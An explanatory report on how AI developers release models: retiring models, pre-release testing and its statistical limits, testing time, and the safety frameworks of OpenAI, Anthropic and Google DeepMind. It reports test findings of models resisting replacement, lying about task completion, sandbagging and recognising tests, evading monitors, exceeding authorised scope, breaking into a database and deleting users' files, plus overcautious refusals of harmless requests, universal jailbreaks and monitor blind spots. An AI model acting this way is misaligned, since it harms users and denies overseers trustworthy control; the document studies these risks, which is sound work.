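Developers who publish a model's weights give up even this degree of control. In February 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5, a competitor to Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Fast Company Middle East describes how people quickly downloaded it, compressed it and published a version that runs offline on a user's own machine. If Z.ai found a dangerous fault in GLM-5, it could publish a corrected model and ask people to switch, but anyone who wanted to keep using the faulty version could do so. People can also train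 safeguards out of a copy they control.

A staged release of weights differs from a staged release of access because nobody can recall copies of published weights. When OpenAI published the medium-sized versions of GPT-2, it could still decide to withhold the full model, but it could not withdraw the versions people already had. This permanence creates a danger, but it also lets outside researchers study the weights without permission and lets users keep a model after its maker has retired it.

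Agents create a different problem because their actions affect other people's systems. Willison gives deleting the wrong files and clearing a production database as examples of accidental damage. As with the throwaway script that merged customer accounts, removing the cause does not repair the damage. The owner can restore deleted files if they kept a backup, but a backup may not help once an agent has sent an email or made a password public.

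So the premise that developers can correct faults in time holds best for models that run on the developer's own computers and only chat with users. It is weaker for models that act on users' behalf, as recent releases increasingly do, and weakest for models whose weights people have downloaded. A fast fix helps most when little irreversible harm can happen before it arrives.

AI developers can also choose which mistakes to risk first. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with cautious safeguards and said it would improve them over time. Developers who used the model complained about the interventions, and some wanted to rely less on Claude. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic addressed this criticism when it released Fable 5.1 in September. Anthropic learned from use while causing problems that it could mostly undo. A user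 whose harmless request Fable refused in June could try again in September or go to a competitor. If Anthropic had started with loose safeguards and tightened them after somebody used the model in an attack, it would have learned too late to protect the victims.

### Are models disposable?

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026 and will remove it from ChatGPT on 23 December, 167 days later. That is slightly less than the six months in which, according to Cherny, all of Claude Code gets rewritten. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to generally retire models "two generations back" to free computing power for newer ones. Models in ChatGPT are becoming disposable in the same sense as code, at least as products, because OpenAI expects to replace them so soon.

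Users sometimes object when a developer replaces a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Infobae's *ChatGPT se renueva* (2026) recalls that some users found the new model colder and asked for the old one back. Many of these users treated GPT-4o as a companion or had built work habits around it. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026.

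The protest also complicates the lesson of April, when people complained that GPT-4o was too agreeable, because four months later people missed its warmth. These may have been different people, and OpenAI had long since withdrawn the April update. But a developer that learns from use still has to decide whether a popular trait is good for users, which complaints and thumbs-up ratings cannot show.

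The retirement of GPT-5.6 has drawn similar protests. According to Infobae, hundreds of posts on X and Reddit asked OpenAI to keep it. Some users say the GPT-6 models summarise too much and lose nuance, and others say only GPT-5.6 Sol is useful for cybersecurity research. The replacement does better in OpenAI's own tests, where GPT-6.2 followed instructions in 78.1% of particularly difficult prompts, compared with 62.5% for GPT-6. The users and OpenAI may both be right, because following instructions and writing with nuance are different skills. The complaint about cybersecurity may partly reflect deliberate limits, since OpenAI reserves its most permissive security models for approved customers.

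Hyrum's Law, the programmers' maxim that users will come to depend on every behaviour of an interface, seems to apply to models too. A company might spend weeks adjusting its prompts to the way GPT-5.6 phrases a summary, and even a better model could break that work. The company can't repair the old model or keep its own copy, as it could with an old version of installed software.

A developer can retire a model and still keep its weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It did so partly because some users value particular models and researchers can still learn from old ones. In tests with invented scenarios, some Claude models had also taken harmful steps to avoid replacement,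 and Anthropic hopes that models will have less reason to do so if retirement isn't final. It also thinks that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Before it retires a model, Anthropic will interview it about its development and use, and record any preferences it expresses about future models.

Keeping a model's weights costs far less than keeping the model available, because a model in use occupies specialised chips that could be running its successor. Anthropic's promise to keep weights therefore doesn't give users continued access, but Anthropic could bring a retired model back, or examine it years later if somebody discovers a fault that its successors share. Anthropic also has to protect the weights for as long as it stores them, since a thief could run a retired model as easily as a current one.

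## Testing before release and what is lost when time is short

Testing before release gives a developer a chance to find faults that it would otherwise learn about from use, after they had hurt somebody. Thorough tests of a model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards have to include the version users will get and leave enough time to fix faults and test again.

### Kinds of test

*Capability tests* measure what a model is able to do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had GPT-5.5 attack a simulated company network in a 32-step exercise that AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model succeeded in one of ten attempts. This score is a lower limit because AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens and found that results kept improving up to the cap. An attacker who used more tokens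 might do better.

*Behaviour tests* measure what a model tends to do. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, and in 29% of samples the model lied about completing it, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. A capability test would not reveal this, because lying about a task takes little ability.

In *red-teaming*, testers attack the safeguards. They mainly look for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets a model to help with many different forbidden requests.

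*Outside evaluation* can involve any of these tests and differs only in who runs them. AISI and Apollo have less reason than OpenAI to want a model to pass, but they depend on OpenAI for access, time and a working version. Nearly 200 early-access partners also used GPT-5.5 before its release and sent feedback, which is more like a small staged release than a test.

| | What it measures | What computers can do quickly | What takes experts' time |
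|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | What the model can do | Run and score thousands of set tasks | Write harder tasks; judge whether the model's advice would work in a laboratory |
| Behaviour test | What the model tends to do | Replay old conversations and flag bad answers | Read the flagged cases; recognise a new kind of fault |
| Red-teaming | Whether the safeguards hold | Try many variations on an attack | Invent new attacks; try again after each fix |

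If a model can't help much with a cyberattack, weak safeguards against cyberattacks do little harm. Once it can, the safety of a public release depends largely on red-teaming, so a developer can't make up for hurried red-teaming with good scores on other tests.

### Replaying old conversations

Behaviour tests have become much easier to automate. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, removed the last answer from each, and had Sol write a new one. Software then labelled the new answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses these labels to forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's answers would break the company's rules on harassment, before any other safeguard takes effect.

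OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the results with what GPT-5.5 actually did. The typical error was a factor of 1.2, so a forecast of 10 cases might correspond to 12 real ones. Errors were larger for rarer faults.

Agent sessions are harder to replay because agents change files and use other systems. OpenAI therefore built a simulator that makes up those systems' responses. When GPT-5.4 was given a real session and a simulated one, it correctly picked the real one 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing.

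The weak point is the software that judges the results. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used an automated monitor that rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and people mainly read the cases rated 3 or 4. OpenAI tested how the monitor would treat unforeseen kinds of misbehaviour by removing one known kind at a time from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still gave 95% of the serious cases at least a 2, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3. A new kind of serious misbehaviour would therefore probably appear in the records without anybody reading about it. OpenAI says it is developing further checks for unusual cases with low ratings.

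### Why testing an early checkpoint is not enough

Apollo tested what OpenAI calls a "representative checkpoint" of GPT-5.5, not the final model. Early checkpoints are useful because testers can start sooner and developers have longer to act on the findings. But training continues after the checkpoint, and further post-training can change a model's behaviour, as happened with the GPT-4o update. The filters around the model are separate software with their own settings, so they can fail even if the model doesn't change.

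A released model may not match its system card for long. In April 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 answered 97.9% of difficult test requests about violent crime acceptably, and 95.9% of those about self-harm. The GPT-5.6 card, published in July, lists GPT-5.5 at 94.0% and 91.7% in the same categories. OpenAI explains that it compares new models with recent versions of older ones, and that policies, graders and test data also change. Some of the drop may come from changes in the tests rather than the model, but a customer who relied on the April figures could not tell how much.

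Testers can use the results from an early checkpoint to decide where to look. But to find out whether the released version is safe, they have to repeat the most important tests on that version, with its final safeguards switched on. They can only do this at the end, when the launch date is close.

### How many trials it takes to rule out a rare fault

Suppose a model has a fault that appears with probability *p* each time somebody uses it. If the trials are independent, the chance that *n* of them all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures can ask how large *p* could be before such a clean result would be surprising, meaning that it would happen less than 5% of the time:

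(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The true rate may be far lower or zero, but the test can't show that.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 100 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 3 million |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
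| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |

Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure, and a model that fails at exactly that rate would still fail about 1,000 times in 100 million uses. Whether this is acceptable depends on the type of failure, since deleting 1,000 company databases would do far more harm than giving 1,000 rude answers.

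Running 300,000 trials is feasible for short chat answers, but if each trial is an hour-long agent task, running them 1,000 at a time would take twelve and a half days. Sorting the results takes more time. An automated judge that wrongly flags one good result in 1,000 would raise about 300 false alarms, and a person would need 50 hours to read them at ten minutes each.

OpenAI used more than 54,000 internal tasks to simulate Astra's behaviour in coding work, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A fault that never appeared in those tests could still occur about once in 18,000 tasks.

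The same caution applies to Astra's best-known result. The Next Web (2026) reports that Astra never tried to go beyond its authorised scope in OpenAI's testing, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards did so 48% of the time. If OpenAI ran 200 trials, a result of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%. That would still be a clear improvement over Sol, but 1.5% is a high rate for an agent that many companies run all day. On 28 September, 25 days after the release began, the AI Security Institute reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in its simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. (A supply-chain attack reaches its victims by tampering with software they depend on.) Both results can be correct, because the tests put the model in different situations.

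### Why real tests prove less than the formula suggests

The formula assumes that every trial is a fresh, random draw from the situations the model will meet in use, which test designers can't achieve. Suppose a team writes 300 scenarios and runs each 1,000 times. If the fault depends mostly on the scenario, the team has learned about 300 situations, not 300,000, and the upper bound is close to 1%. Running the same scenarios for another week would hardly improve the bound, so the team would need people to write new ones.

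Many tests also consist of single questions, whereas people hold long conversations with models. In a paper published on 13 November 2026, Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests may miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model might refuse a request at first and then agree after the user rephrases it several times.

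A model may do well in a test only because it trained on similar examples. To limit this, OpenAI took half the prompts in one set of attacks on Astra from an attacking program it had not used to produce training data.

The assumption of random draws does not hold for attackers. If each attempt to get past a safeguard has a 1% chance of working, someone who makes 100 different attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. They can then reuse the successful method and share it. OpenAI partly allows for this in its tests of Astra by giving an attacker several attempts and counting the model as safe only if it withstands all of them.

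Models can also recognise that they are being tested, which is a different kind of problem. Apollo looks for signs of this in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In 22.1% of samples, GPT-5.5 wrote fairly clearly that it might be in a test of its alignment, compared with 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex.

One of Apollo's tests looks for *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly to hide an ability. GPT-5.5 was given a reason to score below 50%, but it scored 99.6%. However, in 52% of the samples the model remarked that it was probably in a test, and in some of those it identified the test as one for sandbagging or deception. GPT-5.5 may be honest about its abilities, or it may have worked out which answer the testers hoped for. Apollo reported this complication with the result, and found no evidence that the model posed a substantially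 higher risk of catastrophic scheming than earlier ones.

More trials don't solve this problem. If a model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, 300,000 trials that it recognises only give a very precise estimate of how it behaves in tests. Replaying real conversations helps because they look like ordinary use. Reading the model's reasoning also helps, but perhaps less than before, since OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating things in its reasoning. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without detection. These conditions were artificial, and OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol did.

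### How much time testers have had

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups only days to test new models. Its sources were eight people familiar with the matter, who also said that tests were less thorough and had fewer resources, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* identifies the new model as o3. OpenAI replied that safety remained a priority, and pointed to its automated tools and its tests of "near final" models.

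The contrast between six months and a few days probably overstates how much testing time fell. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* says that GPT-4's testers had up to six months, so the contrast compares the longest period for the old model with some of the shortest for the new one. The sources were anonymous, and the other outlets were all repeating the same article, so they add no independent confirmation.

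According to Windows Central, GPT-4's testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into their work. Testers given a few days would have missed them unless they had found them far more quickly. Windows Central also reports a 2024 claim that OpenAI sent out invitations to the GPT-4o launch party before its safety team had run its tests. If that is right, the tests had to fit a launch date that had already been set.

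The evidence on GPT-5.5 is better because OpenAI published it. In April 2026, AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI had a configuration problem. OpenAI released the model anyway, although AISI hadn't been able to check whether the final safeguards worked.

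OpenAI had also hired outside red-teamers, and says that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had found and verified. This shows that OpenAI had dealt with known attacks, but AISI could have looked for new ones. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that the public had only OpenAI's word to rely on, and that no developer should make such a decision alone. It also accepts that the safeguards may well have been good enough, especially since OpenAI can ban suspicious accounts. Zvi's *GPT 5.5* calls the tests "pretty thin" and doubts that they would have caught a new alignment problem or dangerous ability. Zvi was still fairly comfortable with the release, mostly because of how people were reacting to the model.

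The testing of GPT-5.6 looks more careful. Four private red-teaming organisations got access on 3 June 2026, 36 days before the public launch on 9 July. OpenAI says that before the launch it dealt with everything they found. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the limited preview before the launch also allowed for assessments of the model's capabilities. Thirty-six days is much longer than the few days in the Financial Times report and much shorter than six months, but the figure covers only the hired red-teamers, and other tests may have had more or less time.

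The first customers got access to Astra 27 days after the warning about its cyber ability, so nobody had longer than that to test the safeguards OpenAI added in response before customers could use the model. Testing of the model itself had begun earlier, since tests had led to the warning.

Outsiders find it even harder to judge a release when the system card, which describes the model's safety tests, comes late or is missing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

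A card published on launch day may still need corrections. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI amended the card to explain which alignment tests it had built after training the model, and added that not observing failures does not prove reliability across settings. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had set up the test wrongly. Publishing corrections is better than leaving mistakes in place, but a hospital that chose Astra in the first week would have relied on the wrong health scores.

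### Whether automation makes up for lost time

OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times contains a serious argument that a shorter test may be just as good if computers can do in three days what once took people three months. Replayed conversations support this for common faults in chat. With them, OpenAI can now estimate how often a model will break a given rule before anyone outside the company has used the model. A few dozen testers typing questions for six months could not have done this.

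Computers can attack safeguards quickly too. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an older Nvidia chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. That would take one such chip about 80 years, but 10,000 of them could finish in about three days. The best attack found by the search succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks at first, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

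The 700,000 hours of automated search left weaknesses that a few experts could still find, often within hours. AISI discovered universal jailbreaks in every round of its testing of GPT-5.6, and some of them let the model carry out long hacking tasks. OpenAI worked to fix the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected that further testing would find similar ones. AISI had an advantage over real attackers because it could see the exact wording of OpenAI's rules and the reasoning of the software that enforced them.

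Time also limits what red-teamers can measure. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that, for certain kinds of request, one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other. Suppose experts would need ten days to jailbreak one model and a year to jailbreak another. A five-day test would find no jailbreak in either, so it would not show the difference. The institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, so when a short test finds nothing, the most likely explanation is that the testers ran out of time.

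Fixing and retesting also have to happen in order. Testers report a weakness, engineers change the safeguards, and the testers try again, perhaps several times. More chips can shorten each round, but the second round still can't start until the first has finished. With GPT-5.5, the process failed at the last step, AISI's check of the final version.

Developers have better ways to save time than skipping steps. OpenAI uses red-teamers who can draw on their experience of many earlier launches, and it gave those testing GPT-5.6 immediate feedback from its filters. The AI Security Institute has released a tool called optstop, which ends an automated test once the estimate is precise enough and continues testing where uncertainty is high. One month of well-organised testing may therefore find more than three months of badly organised testing. This is a reason to measure what testers have covered,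 but not to assume that a few days are enough.

### When another week is worth the wait

Another week of testing is worth taking when the harm it is expected to avert exceeds the cost of delay:

P × H > C.

*P* is the chance that the extra week of testing reveals a serious fault that earlier tests missed, and that the developer then fixes it or withholds the model. *H* is the harm the fault would have done before someone corrected it. *C* is everything people lose by getting the model a week later.

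In an invented case, *P* is 2% and *C* is $50 million. If the worst likely fault would make a chatbot annoying until the company rolled it back, *H* might be $100 million. The week would then avert $2 million of expected harm, which is less than *C*, so the company should release the model. If the fault could let criminals shut down hospitals, *H* might be $10 billion. The week would then avert $200 million, which is more than *C*, so the company should wait. The chance of finding a fault is the same in both cases, and the decision depends on whether the company can undo the damage.

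*P* also depends on what the developer does with the result. In a deliberately difficult test before its release, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided overwriting other people's changes and data 83% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI released the model with a warning in the system card that it was more inclined to go beyond what users had asked for, though it still did so rarely. Several users then complained that it had deleted their files. OpenAI already knew about the problem, so another week of the same test would have mattered only if the company had been willing to act on the result, as it later was with GPT-6.1 Astra.

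Delaying a release mostly harms different people from those harmed by a fault. A developer that waits loses sales and perhaps its lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A critic at Tech Trenches is less impressed by the delay in *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day it made headlines, though index funds had to buy them that day anyway.

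The victims of a cyberattack, by contrast, may never have used the model. Suppose the developer in the hospital example would pay for only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers. Delaying the release would then save it $20 million and cost it $50 million, so it would release a model that it should have held back. The developer may also overestimate what the delay costs society. If its customers spend the week using a rival's equally good product, the rival gains the sales that the developer loses, and the customers lose little.

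Delaying a release can still harm users, and the developer may not feel all of that harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI brings such cures forward, some people will die because of a delay. For a more immediate example, OpenAI argued that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and repairing weaknesses than at exploiting them in real attacks, so early access would help defenders prepare. It added that this opportunity might not last.

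Both arguments are weaker when applied to a one-week delay than to a general halt. People waiting for a new model still have the old one, so they lose only the difference between the two. Medical researchers and defenders can get early access while testing for the general release continues, as OpenAI's programmes for approved users already allow. Amodei himself concludes in the same essay that developers should slow down.

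Testing also carries risks. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's database during a test, and the AI Security Institute has published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by an agent in one of its own cyber evaluations. An extra week of testing a dangerous model in a poorly isolated environment could do more harm than good.

The missing step for GPT-5.5 was small. AISI had already built its attacks and needed a correctly configured version to try them on. Its previous jailbreak had taken six hours, so even a few days would have given it a reasonable chance of finding another. That delay looks worth it, because OpenAI would have lost some sales and its users would have waited briefly, while the possible harm included irreversible cyberattacks.

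## Safety frameworks and laws as conditions on release

OpenAI decided for itself to release GPT-5.5 before AISI had checked the final safeguards. A *safety framework* is a developer's written policy on the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities before development or release continues. It is meant to settle decisions like OpenAI's before a launch date is close and waiting becomes expensive. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean internet company Naver.

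### The parts of a framework

The rules on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) show the five parts of a framework:

1. The *risk area* is the kind of harm the developer is worried about, here an attack with a chemical or biological weapon.
2. The *capability threshold* is the level of ability that triggers extra safeguards. A model crosses this one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.
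3. The *evaluation* is the testing that tells the developer whether a model has crossed the threshold.
4. The *required safeguards* include filters that block dangerous answers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights.
5. The *decision-makers* are Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy.

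Thresholds are hard to write. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research would be crossed if its models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI had probably doubled the pace of progress. If developers normally gain a factor of 3 from more computing power and another factor of 3 from better algorithms in a year, the total is a factor of 9. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 in a single year.

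Anthropic says it clarified this threshold in April 2026 because readers could have taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity. It revised the threshold again in July to cover cases where AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. If overall progress stays level, the second test isn't met. So Claude could lead most of Anthropic's research without crossing the threshold, as long as the company still needed some of its human researchers.

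Evaluations often give uncertain results. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the same threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. A developer that treats an uncertain result as a crossed threshold will lose time to false alarms, while one that treats it as a pass may lack a safeguard when it is needed. OpenAI had the second problem in July. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

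### Blocking a release or only reporting on it

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Friday. On Monday its testers find that the model can help people make a biological weapon, and the engineers need five weeks to build filters. A rule that forbids release without adequate filters would delay the release until they are ready. A rule that only requires the developer to publish its risk assessment would allow it to report that the filters aren't ready and still release the model on Friday.

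A duty to report can still have some effect. Executives may delay a release rather than publish what they would have to report, and customers, journalists or a court may use the report later. But these pressures work only if the report is honest, specific and early enough for somebody to act on it.

Anthropic's framework now relies heavily on reports. Every three to six months, the company publishes a *Risk Report* on the dangers of all its public models and some internal ones. Its larger models have recently come out about 36 days apart, so it might release two to five of them between reports. If a new model is significantly more capable than those whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, the company must also publish an analysis of the new model. Each Risk Report must explain why the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible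 Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether the company's plans can go ahead.

### One model on its way to release

On 30 September 2026, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, a model that can find and repair security flaws by itself. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) described the model as "rolling out soon". Before general release, it had to pass through the *Frontier Safety Framework* of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory.

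The first stage is testing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the ways somebody might misuse the model, tests against each threshold, and testing by outside organisations. It also covers checks on whether Argon recognised when it was being tested or did badly on purpose, and *elicitation*, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can so that a test doesn't underestimate it. According to Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's safety documents, the report is 217 pages long.

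Google must then have safeguards for whatever the tests find. For Argon, these include further training, filters that run during use, and account monitoring after launch. The third stage is review. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an internal body must approve a model's *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a specific activity is acceptably safe, before the model can go into broad use.

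The last stage is restricted access. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model* reports that Argon went first to trusted security specialists through the Fairwind Programme. Paying developers and subscribers to Google's most expensive plan were to get access next, followed later by everyone else. Google used the early testers' feedback to adjust the safeguards, and took part in a voluntary process that gives the US government access to models before release. On 13 October, 13 days after the announcement, it published a further account of the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

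These dates cover only the last stage. The earlier stages add less time if they overlap. In the hypothetical schedule below, testing takes three weeks, building safeguards takes four, review takes one and restricted access takes two.

| | Safeguards start after testing | Safeguards start with testing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Weeks 1 to 3 | Weeks 1 to 3 |
| Building safeguards | Weeks 4 to 7 | Weeks 1 to 4 |
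| Review | Week 8 | Week 5 |
| Restricted access | Weeks 9 and 10 | Weeks 6 and 7 |
| General release | Week 11 | Week 8 |

Starting work on safeguards early saves three weeks without leaving anything out, but the developer has to know before the tests are finished which safeguards it will need. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a lower set of thresholds that may help. A model that reaches a *tracked capability level* gets assessment and safeguards in proportion to the risk, before it reaches the *critical capability level* that calls for the strictest treatment.

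Some safeguards slow work for as long as they run. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If a training run used all its computing to run monitored models and no more chips were available, 50 days of work would take 60. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's higher security standards for research have caused significant costs and delays.

Outsiders can see that Argon went through these stages but not how demanding each was. Zvi often couldn't tell what a score meant, and found that Google's assessment couldn't rule out that the model had reached several thresholds. The model card reports that red-teaming results "satisfied required launch thresholds", which means little to a reader who doesn't know what the thresholds were.

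### Three frameworks in December 2026

OpenAI's framework is the oldest of the three. According to Constantin, OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, most of which dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. The replacement doesn't seem to have appeared by December. When OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber ability on 1 September, its *Path to Astra* still referred readers to the April 2025 version. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no new framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

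On 29 September, OpenAI published some newer practices separately from its written framework, as guidelines for reinforcement learning. They include tamper-proof records of what agents do and alerts that can pause a training run automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines don't cover internal or public deployment. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework to codify the practices. Its practices may therefore now be stricter than its written framework, but outsiders have less to hold it to than if it had finished rewriting that framework.

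| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version found | *Preparedness Framework* 2, April 2025 | *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4, July 2026 | *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1, April 2026 |
| Thresholds | High and Critical, in three risk areas | Four, each with a company plan and a recommendation for the whole industry | Tracked and critical capability levels |
| Condition on release | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk from a High model | Approval of the risk assessment; a promise to delay only in certain competitive situations | An approved safety case |
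| Condition on earlier work | Safeguards during development for a Critical model | The same promise to delay | A safety case for large-scale internal use of models at the critical level for AI research |
| Who decides | Leadership, advised by a safety group and overseen by a board committee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and a trust | An internal governance body |

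OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model is rated High if it could make known routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open up new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High rating delays only the model's release, while a Critical rating can also delay its development.

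On paper, OpenAI's rule is a condition on release, but the phrase "sufficiently minimize" weakens it because the company decides what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, describes the framework as an improvement on its predecessor but concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment", because its sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work.

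*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the April update, which introduced the tracked levels and raised the standard of security against misuse to cover dishonest insiders and well-funded non-state groups. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page listed 3.1 as the newest version in late July. Argon's October report assesses tracked levels, so Google was still using that approach.

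All three frameworks leave the release decision to the developer, though Anthropic's adds some outside scrutiny. About once a year, Anthropic will commission a review of whether it followed its own procedures. It must also obtain an outside review of any Risk Report that covers a model above the automated research threshold and omits important information. The reviewers cannot stop a release. Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days of receiving the report, and the models it covers may already be in use by then.

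### When a rival does not follow the rules

Each company has considered what to do if a competitor releases dangerous models without similar safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that in this case "we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* describes the clause as a sign of growing competitive pressure.

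Google DeepMind's version is less direct. According to ConductAtlas's summary, the company acknowledges that its security measures bring their full benefit only if "adopted broadly across the AI industry". This gives it a reason to relax the measures one day, but no rule for when to do so. In an earlier version of its framework, from February 2025, the company warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

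Anthropic has made competition part of the basic structure. Its policy describes what the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low, and then adds: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." What it does promise depends on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model above the automated research threshold, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
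| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case | To match their safety or do better, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily to delay |

The table does not cover a close race with a careless competitor. In that case Anthropic could justify going ahead with a *marginal risk* argument, which counts only the danger its own models add to what already exists. It would have to analyse its competitors and describe what it had done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument played a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, would also have to approve the report.

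The problem with relying on marginal risk is that each developer can justify continuing even if all of them would prefer to stop together. Suppose five developers each add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, for a total of 5%. Each can truthfully say that if it stopped alone, the chance would fall only to 4% and the developer would lose its place in the market. If all five reason this way, the chance stays at 5%.

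OpenAI's clause limits this a little by requiring the company to have stronger safeguards than its rival. But if the rival has almost none, OpenAI's safeguards could meet that requirement and still be weak. Two companies could also lower their requirements in turn, each believing the other is the careless one, and there is no outside body to correct them.

### How Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause

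Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy defined capability levels with matching sets of safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if the safeguards weren't ready before a model reached the next level. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

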